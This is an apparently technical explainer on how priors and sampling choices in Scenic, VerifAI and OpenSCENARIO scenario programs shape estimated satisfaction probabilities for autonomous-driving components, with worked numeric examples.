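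Recording why runs are rejected should not be difficult. When a run breaks a temporal requirement, Scenic describes that requirement in the error it raises, and a test tool could save the description. The drone test by Vin and colleagues doesn't have this problem because its log shows no rejections.

### A new scene or the same scene again

After a rejection, the tester can get a replacement run either by drawing a new scene or by simulating the old scene again with new random choices for the other drivers. In Scenic's programming interface, the `simulate` function tries one scene up to `maxIterations` times. Since version 3.0, the default has been a single attempt. If every attempt fails, the function returns no simulation, and the script must handle the failure.

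How a script replaces rejected runs can change the mix of scenes in the results. Suppose 20% of scenes have rain, and Scenic rejects half of the rainy runs but none of the dry ones. The component passes 99.9% of the accepted dry runs and 95% of the accepted rainy ones. A script that draws a new scene after each rejection ends up with rain in 11.1% of its accepted runs and a pass rate of 99.36%. A script that repeats each scene until Scenic accepts a run keeps rain at 20% and gets a pass rate of 98.92%. Only the first pass rate would meet a 99% requirement.

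In general, if a run from some scene survives with probability a, and the script allows m attempts before moving on, the scene's share of the results is proportional to its original probability multiplied by

1 − (1 − a)^m.

With one attempt per scene, this factor equals a. With many attempts, it approaches 1 for every scene that can survive. Moving to a new scene after one attempt conditions whole runs in the same way that Scenic conditions scenes. Repeating the scene preserves the program's mix of weather and starting positions. Either choice can be reasonable, but it should be published with the score.

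### Traffic that reacts to the component

Even if Scenic rejects nothing, two components can meet different traffic under the same program, because other drivers respond to `ego`. Vin and colleagues define the probability of a trace as the probability of its starting scene multiplied by the probability of each later step. The component affects all of these probabilities except that of the starting scene.

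Scenic's tutorial includes a driver who follows the lane, overtakes when an obstacle is less than 20 metres ahead, and takes evasive action when a collision is less than 5 seconds away. If `ego` drives slowly, a driver like this will overtake it often. The table compares two invented components in traffic with such drivers.

| | Component A (faster) | Component B (slower) |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which another car overtakes | 10% | 60% |
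| Pass rate in those runs | 95% | 98% |
| Pass rate in all other runs | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Satisfaction probability | 99.41% | 98.76% |

Component B scores lower because its slow driving causes more overtaking, even though it handles overtaking cars better and is equally good at everything else. If real drivers would overtake it that often, 98.76% is the correct prediction and the company should worry about the slow driving. But if somebody chose the 20-metre rule without evidence, the ranking may only be a result of that choice.

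A tester who wants to compare only how the two components respond to overtaking can apply the same mix of events to both. With overtaking in 10% of runs, component B would score 99.71%. The tester needs to know which runs included overtaking, and Scenic's `record` statement can save that for each run.

Traffic that reacts can also hide a fault. Another driver in the tutorial brakes fully whenever any object comes within 5 metres. Scenic checks the distance at every time step, so with steps of 0.1 seconds this driver responds within about 0.1 seconds. A human driver travelling at 20 metres per second who needs one second to react covers 20 metres before braking. A component that cuts in too closely could therefore pass its test because all the simulated drivers behind it react faster than a human could.

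Changing the reaction time or the 5-metre threshold would alter the satisfaction probability, even if the component and all the starting scenes stayed the same. This also holds when the drivers' reactions come from a model trained on recorded traffic.

### How VerifAI searches for failures

A tester who wants to find failures quickly can steer the simulations towards them. *VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) presents a toolkit for doing this, with four main parts.

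The tester first defines a feature space, the set of quantities that may vary, such as the position, direction and type of each car. These features describe the situation and are far fewer than the pixels in a camera image. The tester can build the space from simple intervals and lists, or write it as a Scenic program. A sampler then picks a point in the space, and VerifAI sends it to the simulator, which returns a trace.

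Next, a monitor checks the trace against the requirement. It can return either pass or fail, or a number that shows how close the run came to failing. If the gap must always stay above 2 metres, the natural score is the smallest gap during the run minus 2. A run whose smallest gap is 2.5 metres scores 0.5, and one whose smallest gap is 1 metre scores −1. Such scores can guide the search before it has found any failures, because a run that scores 0.5 came closer to a violation than one that scores 20.

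VerifAI stores each failing run as a row in an error table, with a column for each feature. The tester can look for feature values that recur in the table, or use the table to generate more training images of the situations that the component gets wrong.

In one experiment by Dreossi and colleagues, a self-driving car had to steer around traffic cones and a broken-down car. The search varied the positions and directions of all objects, the colour of the broken-down car, and the speed and reaction time of the self-driving car. It found that the neural network failed to detect the cones when the car behind them was orange, so the self-driving car changed lanes too late and crashed. An engineer can use this result to repair the network, but calculating a crash rate from it would also require knowing what share of broken-down cars are orange.

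### Passive and active samplers

VerifAI's *Search Techniques* lists two passive samplers, which do not use the results of earlier runs. The random sampler draws each point independently. The Halton sampler follows a fixed sequence that spreads points evenly over the range. For a feature between 0 and 1, such a sequence can begin 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8, 5/8, with each new point falling in a gap left by earlier ones.

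The active samplers use the monitor's scores to choose the next test:

- Cross-entropy sampling starts from a chosen distribution, finds the runs with the lowest scores, and shifts the distribution towards their feature values. It repeats this until most of its draws come from the region where the component does worst.
- Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model that predicts the score at points it has not yet tried. It then tests a point where the predicted score is low or very uncertain.
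- Simulated annealing moves step by step through the feature space, usually towards lower scores. It sometimes accepts a worse step, which helps it escape from a region with no failures.

An author can hand over part of a Scenic program to one of these samplers. Scenic calls the values concerned external parameters. In the braking program from the previous section, the author could replace the line for the gap with

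```
param verifaiSamplerType = 'ce'
gap = VerifaiRange(5, 45)
```

VerifAI now chooses the gap by cross-entropy sampling, provided the test script passes back a score after each run. Scenic still draws the speed and the weather and applies the headway rule. If Scenic rejects a scene, VerifAI chooses the gap again. The author can set the score that the sampler receives for a rejected scene. The sampler moves towards low scores, so a low value would steer it towards invalid scenes.

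Fremont and colleagues write that external parameters "need not have a fixed distribution of values". For example, the distribution of the gap may start out uniform and end up concentrated between 5 and 10 metres. The program's author can choose another starting distribution, such as a bell curve, but VerifAI's cross-entropy sampler has to approximate a smooth curve with a distribution that is constant within each of several intervals.

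If a program omits the line that selects cross-entropy sampling, VerifAI uses the Halton sampler. `VerifaiRange(5, 45)` then covers the same values as `Range(5, 45)`, and just as evenly, so the pass rate over many runs should approach the same satisfaction probability. But the points in a Halton sequence are not independent. The Clopper-Pearson bound assumes independent runs, so a tester who wants to report this bound should use `Range`.

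### Why the failure rate of a search is not a probability of failure

With an active sampler, the share of failing runs depends on how well the search works and how long it runs. A cross-entropy search might find failures in 2 of its first 100 runs and 60 of its last 100. Running it for another hour would raise the overall failure rate, even though the component and the road stayed the same.

Importance weighting can convert the results of a search into a probability under the program. Write p(x) for the probability of situation x under the program, s(x) for its probability under the search distribution, and f(x) for the chance that a run in situation x fails. Then

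P(fail) = Σ p(x) · f(x) = Σ s(x) · [p(x) / s(x)] · f(x).

The expression on the right is an average over the search distribution, with each failure weighted by p(x)/s(x). To estimate it, the tester adds up the weights of the failed runs and divides by the total number of runs.

Suppose the lead car brakes hard in 1% of runs under the program, but the search makes it brake hard in half of 1,000 runs. The component fails in 100 of these 500 runs and in none of the others. The raw failure rate is 10%. Each run with hard braking has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the weighted failure rate is

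100 × 0.02 / 1,000 = 0.2%.

This agrees with a direct calculation, because the component fails in 20% of hard-braking runs and hard braking makes up 1% of the program distribution. The estimated satisfaction probability is 99.8%, whereas the raw count would have given 90%.

Weighting can also greatly reduce computation. The standard error of this estimate is about 0.02 percentage points. In 1,000 runs drawn directly from the program, the lead car would brake hard only about ten times, and the standard error would be 0.14 points. A tester would need about 55,000 such runs to match the precision of the weighted search.

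This comparison assumes that the component never fails in ordinary driving, but the search included only 500 ordinary runs. At 95% confidence, 500 passes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.6%. Because ordinary driving makes up 99% of the program distribution, undetected failures there could add almost 0.6 percentage points to the estimate of 0.2%. Each ordinary run has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98, so one failure among them would count as much as 99 failures with hard braking and would roughly double the estimate.

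### When weights are unavailable or too variable

A tester can calculate p(x)/s(x) only if both p(x) and s(x) are known. Bayesian optimisation normally selects the single most promising point, so there is no density s(x) to divide by. Cross-entropy sampling has a density, but it changes during the search, so the tester must record s(x) as VerifAI draws each point. Even then, the runs depend on one another, and the Clopper-Pearson bound does not apply to weighted failures.

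Features that the search does not change cause no difficulty. If Scenic draws the weather from the same distribution with or without the search, the weather's probability is a factor in both p(x) and s(x) and cancels in their ratio.

The search must also be able to reach every situation in which the component might fail. If s(x) is zero somewhere, the weighted estimate omits any failures there. The weights of all runs, including the passes, should average about 1, as they do in the braking example. An average well below 1 suggests that the search has missed part of the program distribution.

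Requirements on scenes complicate this check because they rescale p and s by different factors, which the tester may not know. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of runs cancels these factors, but it also makes the average weight always equal 1, so the check can no longer detect a problem.

Weights become too variable when a search changes many random choices at once, because the weights for independent choices multiply. For example, two seconds of braking by the lead car involve 20 draws of its braking strength. Suppose a search draws each strength from the upper half of its range 75% of the time, compared with 50% under the program. Each draw then has a weight of 2/3 if it comes from the upper half and 2 if it comes from the lower half. The average squared weight is 4/3 for one draw and (4/3)²⁰, or about 315, for twenty.

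A common rule of thumb divides the number of runs by this average. By that measure, 1,000 runs of the search contain about as much information as three ordinary runs. The rule can give too low a figure if the failures occur where the weights are small, but the tester usually doesn't know in advance whether they do. If the search changed only one strength per run, drawn before the braking starts, its 1,000 runs would contain as much information as 750 ordinary runs.

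One way to limit the weights is to draw a fixed share of the tests from the program itself. If 20% of the tests come from the program, s(x) is at least 0.2 · p(x) for every situation, so no weight can exceed 5. Drawing from the program also lets the search reach every situation the program can produce.

The simplest alternative is to use the search only for finding faults, then repair the component and estimate the satisfaction probability from a fresh sample. VerifAI's `ScenicSampler` can draw this sample from the distribution that a Scenic program defines, but only if the program contains no external parameters with an active sampler.

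Dreossi and colleagues studied variations of a real accident from March 2017 in Tempe, Arizona, using random draws from a program that varied the starting positions. In the accident, a self-driving car was crossing an intersection when a human driver turned left and hit it. Two lanes of stopped traffic had hidden the cars from each other. They wanted to know how early the intersection would have to warn the self-driving car for it to avoid the crash reliably.

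### A failure rate over an arbitrary range

Dreossi and colleagues also tested a neural network that balances a pole on a moving cart, a standard exercise in machine learning. They varied the cart's starting position and rotation and the pole's mass and length. A run failed if the cart moved more than about 2.4 metres or the pole leaned more than about 12 degrees. The controller failed in 38 of 1,000 runs.

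It is unclear how VerifAI chose these runs. The plot's caption describes the draws as random, but the main text describes a search guided by the score used to train the controller. If the search was guided, the 3.8% figure partly reflects how well the search found failures.

If the draws were uniform, 3.8% is a failure rate over the ranges the researchers picked for the four quantities. Doubling the range of pole lengths would reduce the rate to 1.9% if the controller could balance all the added poles, and raise it to 51.9% if the controller could balance none. Importance weights could correct for the choice of range only if someone supplied p(x), the probability of each combination of pole and starting position occurring in use.

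## Who sets the numbers when there is no data

The pole-balancing experiment had no input distribution p(x) because nobody had measured which poles and starting positions the controller would meet in use. Testers of driving systems also often lack data on some feature of the road, but every program they run contains a prior for it. If the program's author doesn't specify a number, the library, the simulator or the tool that generated the program supplies one.

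### Defaults in Scenic's libraries

Scenic's general driving library, which works with several simulators, makes every car 2 metres wide and 4.5 metres long unless the scenario's author changes this. It places pedestrians uniformly over the sidewalks and crosswalks, facing in a uniformly random direction. On a map where crosswalks make up 3% of the walkable area, 3% of default pedestrians therefore start on a crosswalk. Of those on a sidewalk beside a road, one in six faces within 30 degrees of directly toward the road, although most real pedestrians on a sidewalk walk parallel to the road.

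The general library has no default for weather or time of day. Those defaults come from the libraries for particular simulators, such as CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and the video game Grand Theft Auto V (GTA V), which researchers have used to produce road images.

| | GTA V library (Scenic version 1) | CARLA library |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | 14 types with fixed weights | all presets equally likely |
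| Time of day | uniform over 24 hours | part of the weather preset |
| Car model | 13 models equally likely | all models on a list equally likely |

The weather weights in Scenic's GTA V library add up to 100. "Extra sunny" has the highest, at 20, while rain and thunder have 5 each. The four snowy types have 1.25 each, which suggests somebody gave snow 5% and divided it by four. The code includes no source for any of these figures. The library draws the time of day separately and uniformly, so by default a scene is as likely to be set at three in the morning as at five in the afternoon, and snow is equally likely at both times.

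The default traffic is also odd in places. In the code that connects Scenic to GTA V, the bus has a weight of zero, and the list of models contains no lorries or motorcycles. One of the 13 equally likely models is a park ranger's vehicle, which therefore makes up about 8% of the default traffic.

Car colour is the only default with a stated source. Scenic uses a 2012 survey by the paint manufacturer DuPont, in which 24% of cars were white, 19% black, 16% silver, 15% grey and 10% red, with the remaining 16% blue, brown, gold or green. The code then adds Gaussian noise to the hue, saturation and lightness. A developer's comment beside this step reads "TODO improve this?".

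None of the nine base colours is orange, the colour that made the network in Dreossi and colleagues' experiment miss the traffic cones, so orange cars appear only through the noise. If orange means a hue between 15 and 45 degrees on the colour wheel, the noise turns about a quarter of the red cars orange (2.5% of all cars), along with some of the brown and gold ones. The share of orange cars depends on the noise's standard deviation of 0.1, which the developers had apparently already considered changing.

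These defaults suit the GTA V library's first use, in which Fremont and colleagues produced varied images for training and testing a car detector. They are less suitable for estimating a satisfaction probability. For example, Scenic's CARLA library by default draws the weather uniformly from the simulator's presets. CARLA's 14 original presets combine seven kinds of weather, three of them rainy, with two times of day, noon and sunset. A uniform draw over these presets gives rain in 43% of runs and never gives night.

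The braking component from the first section passes 99.9% of dry runs and 95% of rainy ones. With rain in 43% of runs, it scores 97.8%. With the GTA V weights, counting rain and thunder together as 10%, it would score 99.4%. A regulator who requires 99% would reject the component with the first weighting and accept it with the second, even though the author of the test did not specify the weather.

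### What rain means in a simulator

The word "rain" has no meaning in Scenic itself, and Fremont and colleagues leave the details of rendering to the simulator. The GTA V interface uses two global parameters, `time` and `weather`. It ignores any others and prints a warning that they are unused. The braking program in the second section sets a parameter called `rain`. If a program for GTA V did the same, the images would show the library's default weather, and the program's 20% chance of rain would have no effect on them.

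In CARLA, rain changes the camera image but not how the car brakes. CARLA's *World and client* notes that weather changes "do not affect physics". According to an older page of Scenic's documentation, the amount of rain affects only the colour camera, so a component that relies on another sensor would perform equally well in a downpour.

Suppose the braking component fails in 5% of real rainy runs, 4% because the tyres slip and 1% because the camera misjudges the distance. CARLA would reproduce only the camera failures, so the component would pass 99% of simulated rainy runs. With rain in 43% of runs, it would pass 99.5% of all runs, compared with 97.8% if the simulator also modelled the slippery road. To include the tyre failures, the tester would have to reduce the tyres' grip separately and link the reduction to the weather, because an accurate rain probability wouldn't produce them on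 its own.

A standard can define the quantity more precisely. ASAM, an industry body, publishes standards for vehicle development, including the scenario format OpenSCENARIO. ASAM's *Environment actors* measures precipitation intensity as a speed, since rainfall is a depth of water per unit of time. Two testers can then agree on 5 millimetres per hour, although the effect of that much rain on cameras and tyres still depends on the simulator.

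### Ranges that authors choose by hand

Authors who write their own numbers often give only a range. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that scores driving systems against 19 rules, from avoiding collisions to keeping passengers comfortable. It contains 200 Scenic programs for common situations and 27 for near-accidents. A generator writes the programs for common situations from a short description of the vehicles, their manoeuvres and their relative positions.

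Chang and colleagues print in full a program in which each car has a target speed between 6 and 11 metres per second. A pedestrian starts 5 to 15 metres along the road from the tested car and walks at 1 to 3 metres per second. They give no source for these limits. The car speeds correspond to about 22 to 40 kilometres per hour, so the program does not cover faster city traffic.

The ranges are external parameters for a search tool, so they only had to include the interesting cases. If somebody reused the program to estimate a probability and replaced `VerifaiRange(1, 3)` with `Range(1, 3)`, half of the pedestrians would move faster than 2 metres per second, which is faster than most people walk.

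Chang and colleagues also had to choose 100 situations from the 3,232 combinations of manoeuvres and positions that their generator can produce with two other vehicles and a pedestrian. They wrote each combination as a list of seven attributes and repeatedly selected the one that differed most from those already chosen. Every combination they left out differs from a selected one in at most two attributes.

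This is a good way to get variety from a small number of programs. But each program gets 30 runs, whether it describes something that happens on every trip or something most drivers never see. An average over the benchmark gives each of the 100 combinations a weight of 1%, which nobody intended as an estimate of how often that combination occurs.

### Why a uniform range is not neutral

The mix of speeds in a test depends on which quantity the author makes uniform, as the braking-distance example in the first section showed. A short calculation gives the effect of this choice on the score.

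Take speeds from 5 to 25 metres per second. Let h(v) be the quantity that the author makes uniform, such as the braking distance at speed v. The probability density of the speed is then

|h′(v)| / |h(25) − h(5)|,

where h′(v) is the rate at which the quantity changes with speed. If h is the speed itself, the density is a constant 1/20. Braking distance is v²/(2a) for a constant deceleration a, which gives a density of v/300, so high speeds are more likely. The deceleration cancels. The author could also make the time needed to drive 100 metres uniform between 4 and 20 seconds. This gives a density of 6.25/v², which favours low speeds.

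The table applies all three to the component from the second section, which passes 99.9% of runs at up to 20 metres per second and 96% of faster runs.

| Uniform quantity | Share of cars above 20 m/s | Satisfaction probability |
|---|---|---|
| Time to drive 100 metres | 6.25% | 99.66% |
| Speed | 25% | 98.93% |
| Braking distance | 37.5% | 98.44% |

With a 99% requirement, the component passes only if the author happened to think in terms of travel time, even though all three tests cover the same speeds.

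The same problem arises with a choice from a list. The ScenicRules program picks a four-way intersection uniformly at random, then picks one of its incoming lanes the same way. An intersection with 4 incoming lanes therefore gets as many tests as one with 12, and each of its lanes gets three times as many as a lane at the larger intersection. Picking uniformly from a list of all the lanes in the city would instead send three times as many tests to the larger intersection. Neither method accounts for how many cars use each lane.

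Uniform ranges also make unusual combinations common. The printed ScenicRules program has seven ranges. If all were independent and uniform, all seven values would fall in the middle half of their ranges in only one scene in 128. In the other 127, at least one car speed, pedestrian speed, distance or braking force would be in the top or bottom quarter of its range. A tester who estimates a probability from these scenes assumes that real traffic is equally varied.

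### Leaving out a correlation

An author who draws two features separately makes them independent, usually without thinking about it. The ScenicRules program draws each car's target speed separately, from between 6 and 11 metres per second. If the draws are uniform, the target speeds of two cars will differ by more than 2.5 metres per second in a quarter of scenes. Cars that follow each other in dense traffic drive at nearly the same speed, so a test of dense traffic that used these draws would contain far too many large speed differences.

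Suppose a component passes 96% of runs in which it approaches the car in front at more than 2.5 metres per second, and 99.9% of all others. If the scenario program draws the two cars' speeds independently, such an approach occurs in 12.5% of runs and the component scores 99.41%. With one shared speed it would score 99.9%, so the missing correlation here makes the component look worse than it is.

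Assuming independence can also make the component look better than it is. Suppose it rains in 10% of scenes, a pedestrian runs across the road in 10%, and the component fails in 20% of scenes with both. If rain and running are independent, they coincide in 1% of scenes and cause failures in 0.2%. But people run to get out of the rain. If pedestrians run in half of the rainy scenes, the two coincide in 5% of scenes and cause failures in 1%, although the overall shares of rain and running are unchanged.

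Checking each number in the program separately would not reveal the mistake, since 10% rain and 10% running pedestrians could both be correct while the program is wrong about how often they occur together. A program with seven features has 21 pairs that might be correlated, and it specifies how each pair is related even if its author considered none of them.

### What OpenSCENARIO leaves to its users

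ASAM publishes OpenSCENARIO in two forms, an XML file format and a programming-style language called the DSL. The XML format separates a scenario from the probabilities of its parameter values. According to ASAM's *Parameters*, which covers version 1.3.0, every parameter has a type and a default value, and constraints can limit it to reasonable values. External tools may overwrite the global parameters, for example with values from a separate parameter distribution file. Without such a file or tool, the scenario runs with its defaults as a single concrete test.

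This separation lets a tester change the mix of speeds without touching the scenario, and a reviewer can find most of the priors in one place. In Scenic, the probabilities are spread through the code and the libraries it imports. Anyone who publishes a satisfaction probability using the separate format needs to name both files. But the format is more limited than Scenic, because the simulator sets parameter values when it loads the scenario and cannot change them during the run. A parameter can give each lead driver a random braking strength, but not one that varies from step to step as in the Scenic example.

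The DSL can express the ranges but has fewer built-in distributions. ASAM's *Parameter distributions*, an annex to version 2.1.0, puts normal, uniform and Poisson distributions outside the scope of the standard and shows how to get them from external functions. Version 2.0.0 had the same limitation. The examples include a weighted choice of vehicle type, with 30% cars, 30% trucks and 40% motorcycles, presumably to show the syntax rather than describe an actual road.

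One example in the annex gets a car's speed from an external function called `highway_speed_dist`, with a minimum of 80 and a maximum of 130. The scenario file contains only the function's name and the two limits, while the shape of the distribution is in separate C++ code that each user has to write. Two companies could therefore accurately report running the same standard scenario file even though their speed distributions differ. If one makes the function uniform, 20% of its cars will exceed 120, compared with only 6% if the other uses a bell curve centred on 105 with a standard deviation of 10, cut off at the limits.

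In a guide for users moving from the XML format to the DSL, ASAM explains that a distribution "hints at how the parameter is to be varied" across many test cases. A distribution written for this purpose need not match how often the values occur on the road, and the file format doesn't indicate whether it does.

### Foreseeable ranges in regulation

Regulators often avoid the question of frequency by describing a set of situations that a system must handle. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, forbids an active system to cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". For a slower car that cuts in from another lane, it turns this into a formula. The system must avoid a collision if the time to collision, when the other car enters the lane, is more than

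v/(2 · 6) + 0.35 seconds,

where v is the difference in speed in metres per second and 6 is a deceleration in metres per second squared. The rule applies if the other car keeps its speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

If the other car is 10 metres per second slower, the limit is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres. The system is therefore required to avoid a collision at 12 metres but not at 11. A tester can use the formula directly as the assumption of a contract. But the regulation does not state how often drivers cut in at 12, 20 or 60 metres, and those frequencies are unnecessary because the duty applies in all of these cases.

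The missing frequencies matter once a tester estimates a satisfaction probability over the same region. Suppose a component fails in 5% of cut-ins closer than 20 metres and in none of the others. If the tester makes all gaps from 12 to 60 metres equally likely, one cut-in in six is that close and the estimate is 99.2%. If real drivers cut in that closely only 2% of the time and the tester samples gaps at that rate, the estimate is 99.9%. Both tests stay within the range that the regulation defines.

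The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association takes a similar approach in its safety evaluation framework. It uses recorded traffic to decide which situations are foreseeable, and a model of a competent and careful human driver to decide which collisions are preventable. Data help set the limits of each range, but those limits don't determine how to weight the cases within them.

Someone also has to decide which cut-ins count as foreseeable. If the framework kept the middle 99% of each of three independent quantities, such as speed, gap and sideways speed, the test would cover 97% of cut-ins. The excluded 3% would include the fastest and closest ones. Choosing 99% is a judgement about acceptable risk that cannot be made from traffic data alone.

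### Language models as authors

A tester can now describe a situation in ordinary English and have a language model write the program. An early system of this kind, ScenicNL (Elmaaroufi and colleagues, 2024), turned crash reports into Scenic programs and used probability distributions to represent details that the reports left uncertain. *Chat2Scenic* (Gao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes ScenicNL as a chain of several language models that uses compiler error messages to correct the code.

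Chang and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, to write their 27 near-accident programs from collision reports that companies had filed in California. Each program took about 30 seconds and usually needed only minor manual corrections. Their prompt includes instructions for writing a range and an example with speeds from 7 to 10 metres per second, but no advice on how to choose the limits. It specifies the same CARLA map, Town04, for every report. It also forbids comments in the code, so the model cannot note beside a range whether the limits came from the collision report, the example or neither.

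*Chat2Scenic* builds a program in pieces, starting with the map, the weather and the vehicle model. A detector based on a language model looks for these three settings in the user's description and gives each a confidence score. If a setting scores below 0.6, or the detector doesn't find it, the system uses a default, which is Town05 for the map, ClearNoon for the weather and a Lincoln MKZ saloon for the vehicle.

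A user who does not mention the weather therefore gets a clear noon in every run. Someone who writes the program by hand and leaves out the weather gets a CARLA preset that the Scenic library picks at random. The braking component would score 99.9% in the first test and 97.8% in the second, assuming the 14 original presets and a simulator that models wet roads. The threshold also removes uncertainty that a scenario program could express. If the detector is 55% confident that the description implies rain, *Chat2Scenic* sets the probability of rain to zero, although a weighted draw could keep it at 55%.

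Gao and colleagues tested the system on 123 descriptions from three sources: a CARLA driving competition, US crash data and UN vehicle regulations. With Gemini 3 Flash, 76.4% of the programs ran in the simulator, compared with 30.1% and 16.3% for two earlier systems using the same model. For programs that ran, human graders compared the result with the description, layer by layer, and found an average match of 76.1%. Weather and time of day scored 96%, but objects and their movements scored 58.2%. Multiplying the share that ran by the average match gives an overall score of 58.2%.

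None of these measures concerns probabilities. If a description mentions a pedestrian stepping into the road, a program that sets the pedestrian's speed at 1 to 3 metres per second could get the same grade as one that sets it at 1 to 10. Twelve of the 123 descriptions come from Regulation No. 157, which gives no frequencies, so the language model has to invent any that the program needs.

Chang and colleagues compared their benchmark's rules with human judgement on a public dataset of 92 situations, and the rules matched people's driving preferences about 81% of the time. They report no similar check of the speed ranges, whether a person or a model wrote them. Newer language models will probably write more programs that run. Their numbers may also reflect useful facts about traffic, but somebody would still have to compare them with observed frequencies to confirm this.

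### The case for asking experts

When data are missing, the alternative to an expert's estimate is usually a default or a uniform range. Both are also estimates, made by people who weren't considering the situation being tested. A traffic engineer who has spent years at a particular junction will know things that can't be inferred from a map, such as that drivers there slow down in rain and that cyclists ignore one of the signals. Experts can also reason about situations with no records at all, such as how drivers will behave around a new kind of vehicle. And an estimate recorded with the expert's name and reasoning is easier to challenge than a weight buried in a software library.

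Structured elicitation is a set of methods for getting such estimates more reliably than by asking for a best guess. In the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed, each expert gives three values for an unknown quantity, such as 0.6, 1.1 and 2.5 seconds for the reaction time of a driver whose view is partly blocked. The expert believes the true value has a 5% chance of being below the first, a 50% chance of being below the second and a 95% chance of being below the third.

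The experts also answer test questions in the same format, whose answers only the organiser knows. With 20 such questions, about two true values should fall outside a well-calibrated expert's outer limits. If eight do, the expert is almost certainly overconfident, because a well-calibrated expert would have eight or more fall outside only about once in 2,400 attempts. The organiser gives more weight to experts who are well calibrated and whose ranges are narrow enough to be useful, and combines their answers into one distribution. In other methods, such as the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, the experts discuss their individual estimates and agree on one distribution.

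When experts supply the numbers for a scenario program, questions about countable events work better than questions about abstract parameters. An engineer can picture 1,000 cars on a wet motorway and estimate how many leave less than one second of headway, but few people could give a sensible standard deviation for the logarithm of the gap. The organiser can also ask how many of the cars with less than one second of headway are travelling above 100 kilometres per hour, and use the answer to include a correlation between speed and headway in the program.

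### The case against

Overconfidence is the best-known problem. Experts, like other people, commonly give 90% ranges that contain the true value much less than 90% of the time. Cooke's test questions can detect this, but only if they resemble the questions the experts are needed for. An engineer who is well calibrated on average speeds may be poor at estimating how often a driver brakes for no reason.

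The method is weakest for rare events, which often decide the result of a safety test. Three values at 5%, 50% and 95% don't show what happens once in 100,000 trips, so the person who fits a curve through them chooses that part of the distribution. Two curves can agree at all three points and differ by a factor of ten in the tail. Asking an expert 20 test questions also cannot show whether they are right about a one-in-100,000 chance.

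Experts' estimates can also be anchored by numbers they have already seen. An expert who first sees a default of 5% rain will tend to give an estimate near 5%, while one who first sees 43% will tend to give a higher estimate. The organiser should therefore ask for estimates before showing anyone the existing program. The choice of experts can also affect the answer, particularly if the company whose system is being tested chooses them.

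Elicitation is also slow. ScenicRules has 227 programs, so with seven ranges in each, a panel would have to set almost 1,600 distributions, plus any correlations between them. It could perhaps handle a few dozen. The tester can start with the features that most affect the component's pass rate, such as rain or high speed for the braking component, and leave the colour of the other cars at its default unless the component turns out to be sensitive to it.

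## Priors fitted to recorded traffic, weather and behaviour

For common features of the road, a tester can use recordings instead of an expert's estimate. Drones, roadside cameras and sensor-equipped cars have recorded in detail how people follow other vehicles, merge and brake. To turn these recordings into a prior, the tester has to find the relevant events, fit a distribution to them and work out how often they happen, and a mistake at any of these steps changes the test result.

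### Finding cut-ins in a recording

*A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (de Gelder and Op den Camp, 2023) finds cut-ins automatically by giving vehicles tags such as "changing lane", "braking" or "leading vehicle", each with a start and end time. It identifies a cut-in by a combination of tags, for example when a neighbouring car changes lane and becomes the leading vehicle.

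The tester reduces each cut-in to a few numbers. In *Comparing Normalizing Flows with Kernel Density Estimation in Estimating Risk*, de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2025) extracted 2,916 cut-ins from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. They described each one by the speeds of the two cars, the sideways speed of the car changing lane, and the distance between the cars at the start.

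They also assumed that the other car keeps a constant forward speed. The test therefore treats a driver who cuts in and then brakes as one who cuts in and drives on, which is easier to handle. A fifth number could describe the braking, but each extra number leaves fewer recordings for each combination of values.

### Fitting a density

Kernel density estimation places a small bell curve on every recorded event and averages the curves. With N events of d numbers each, the estimated density at x is

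f(x) = 1/(N·hᵈ) · Σ K((x − xᵢ)/h),

where xᵢ is a recorded event, K is the bell curve and h, the bandwidth, sets its width. De Gelder and Op den Camp first rescale each number to a standard deviation of 1, because h is the same in every direction.

To sample from this density, the program picks a recorded cut-in at random and adds Gaussian noise to each of its four numbers. A Scenic author can do this in a custom distribution. Because the four numbers come from the same event, the sample largely keeps the correlations that would be lost by sampling each number from a separate range. The noise can produce impossible values, such as a negative gap, and rejecting them with a requirement changes the distribution slightly.

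Both studies choose the bandwidth by leave-one-out cross-validation. For each candidate bandwidth, the software removes each event in turn and uses the remaining events to estimate the density at the removed one. It keeps the bandwidth that makes the removed events most probable overall. Most events are ordinary driving, so they largely determine the bandwidth, even though failures depend on extreme driving.

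Suppose a component fails only at gaps under 8 metres, the shortest of 2,916 recorded gaps is 12 metres, and all the others are long enough to ignore. With a bandwidth of 2 metres, the density gives a failing gap in about 8 of every million cut-ins. Doubling the bandwidth to 4 metres raises this to 54, so the estimated failure rate is about seven times as high. We can't tell from the recordings which estimate is closer, because they contain no gap under 8 metres.

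### Two densities and a forty-fold difference

De Gelder and colleagues compared kernel density estimation with normalizing flows, in which a neural network learns to reshape a standard bell curve to match the data. They fitted both methods to part of the cut-in data and compared the probabilities each gave to the remaining cut-ins. The flows fitted better overall when more than 30% of the data was used for fitting. For the most extreme cut-ins, kernel density estimation was better with 40% of the data or less, and the two were about equal with more.

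They then simulated a model of a careful driver on cut-ins drawn from each density. The estimated collision probability was roughly 40 times higher with kernel density estimation. They suspect that this method exaggerates the tails of the distribution, where the collisions occur, but they had no true value to check against.

A factor of 40 could easily change the result of a test. If one density gives a failure in 100,000 cut-ins and the other gives one in 2,500, a regulator who requires a 99.99% success rate would accept the component under the first and reject it under the second. The estimated collision probability also fell for both methods as de Gelder and colleagues used more of their recordings. With kernel density estimation, this happens because more events lead to a smaller bandwidth and therefore a lighter tail.

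The difficulty is common because a reasonably good component fails mostly in situations that drivers rarely create. *Few-Shot Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Scenario Similarity Learning* (2024) found that the cut-ins that made a simulated car crash had a frequency close to zero in human driving.

### From cut-ins to failures per hour

A satisfaction probability for cut-ins applies only once a cut-in has begun. To get a failure rate for driving as a whole, the tester also needs the exposure, which is the expected number of cut-ins per hour:

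failures per hour = occurrences per hour × probability of failure per occurrence.

The table applies this to an invented component.

| Scenario | Occurrences per hour | Probability of failure | Failures per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-in | 2 | 1 in 100,000 | 20 |
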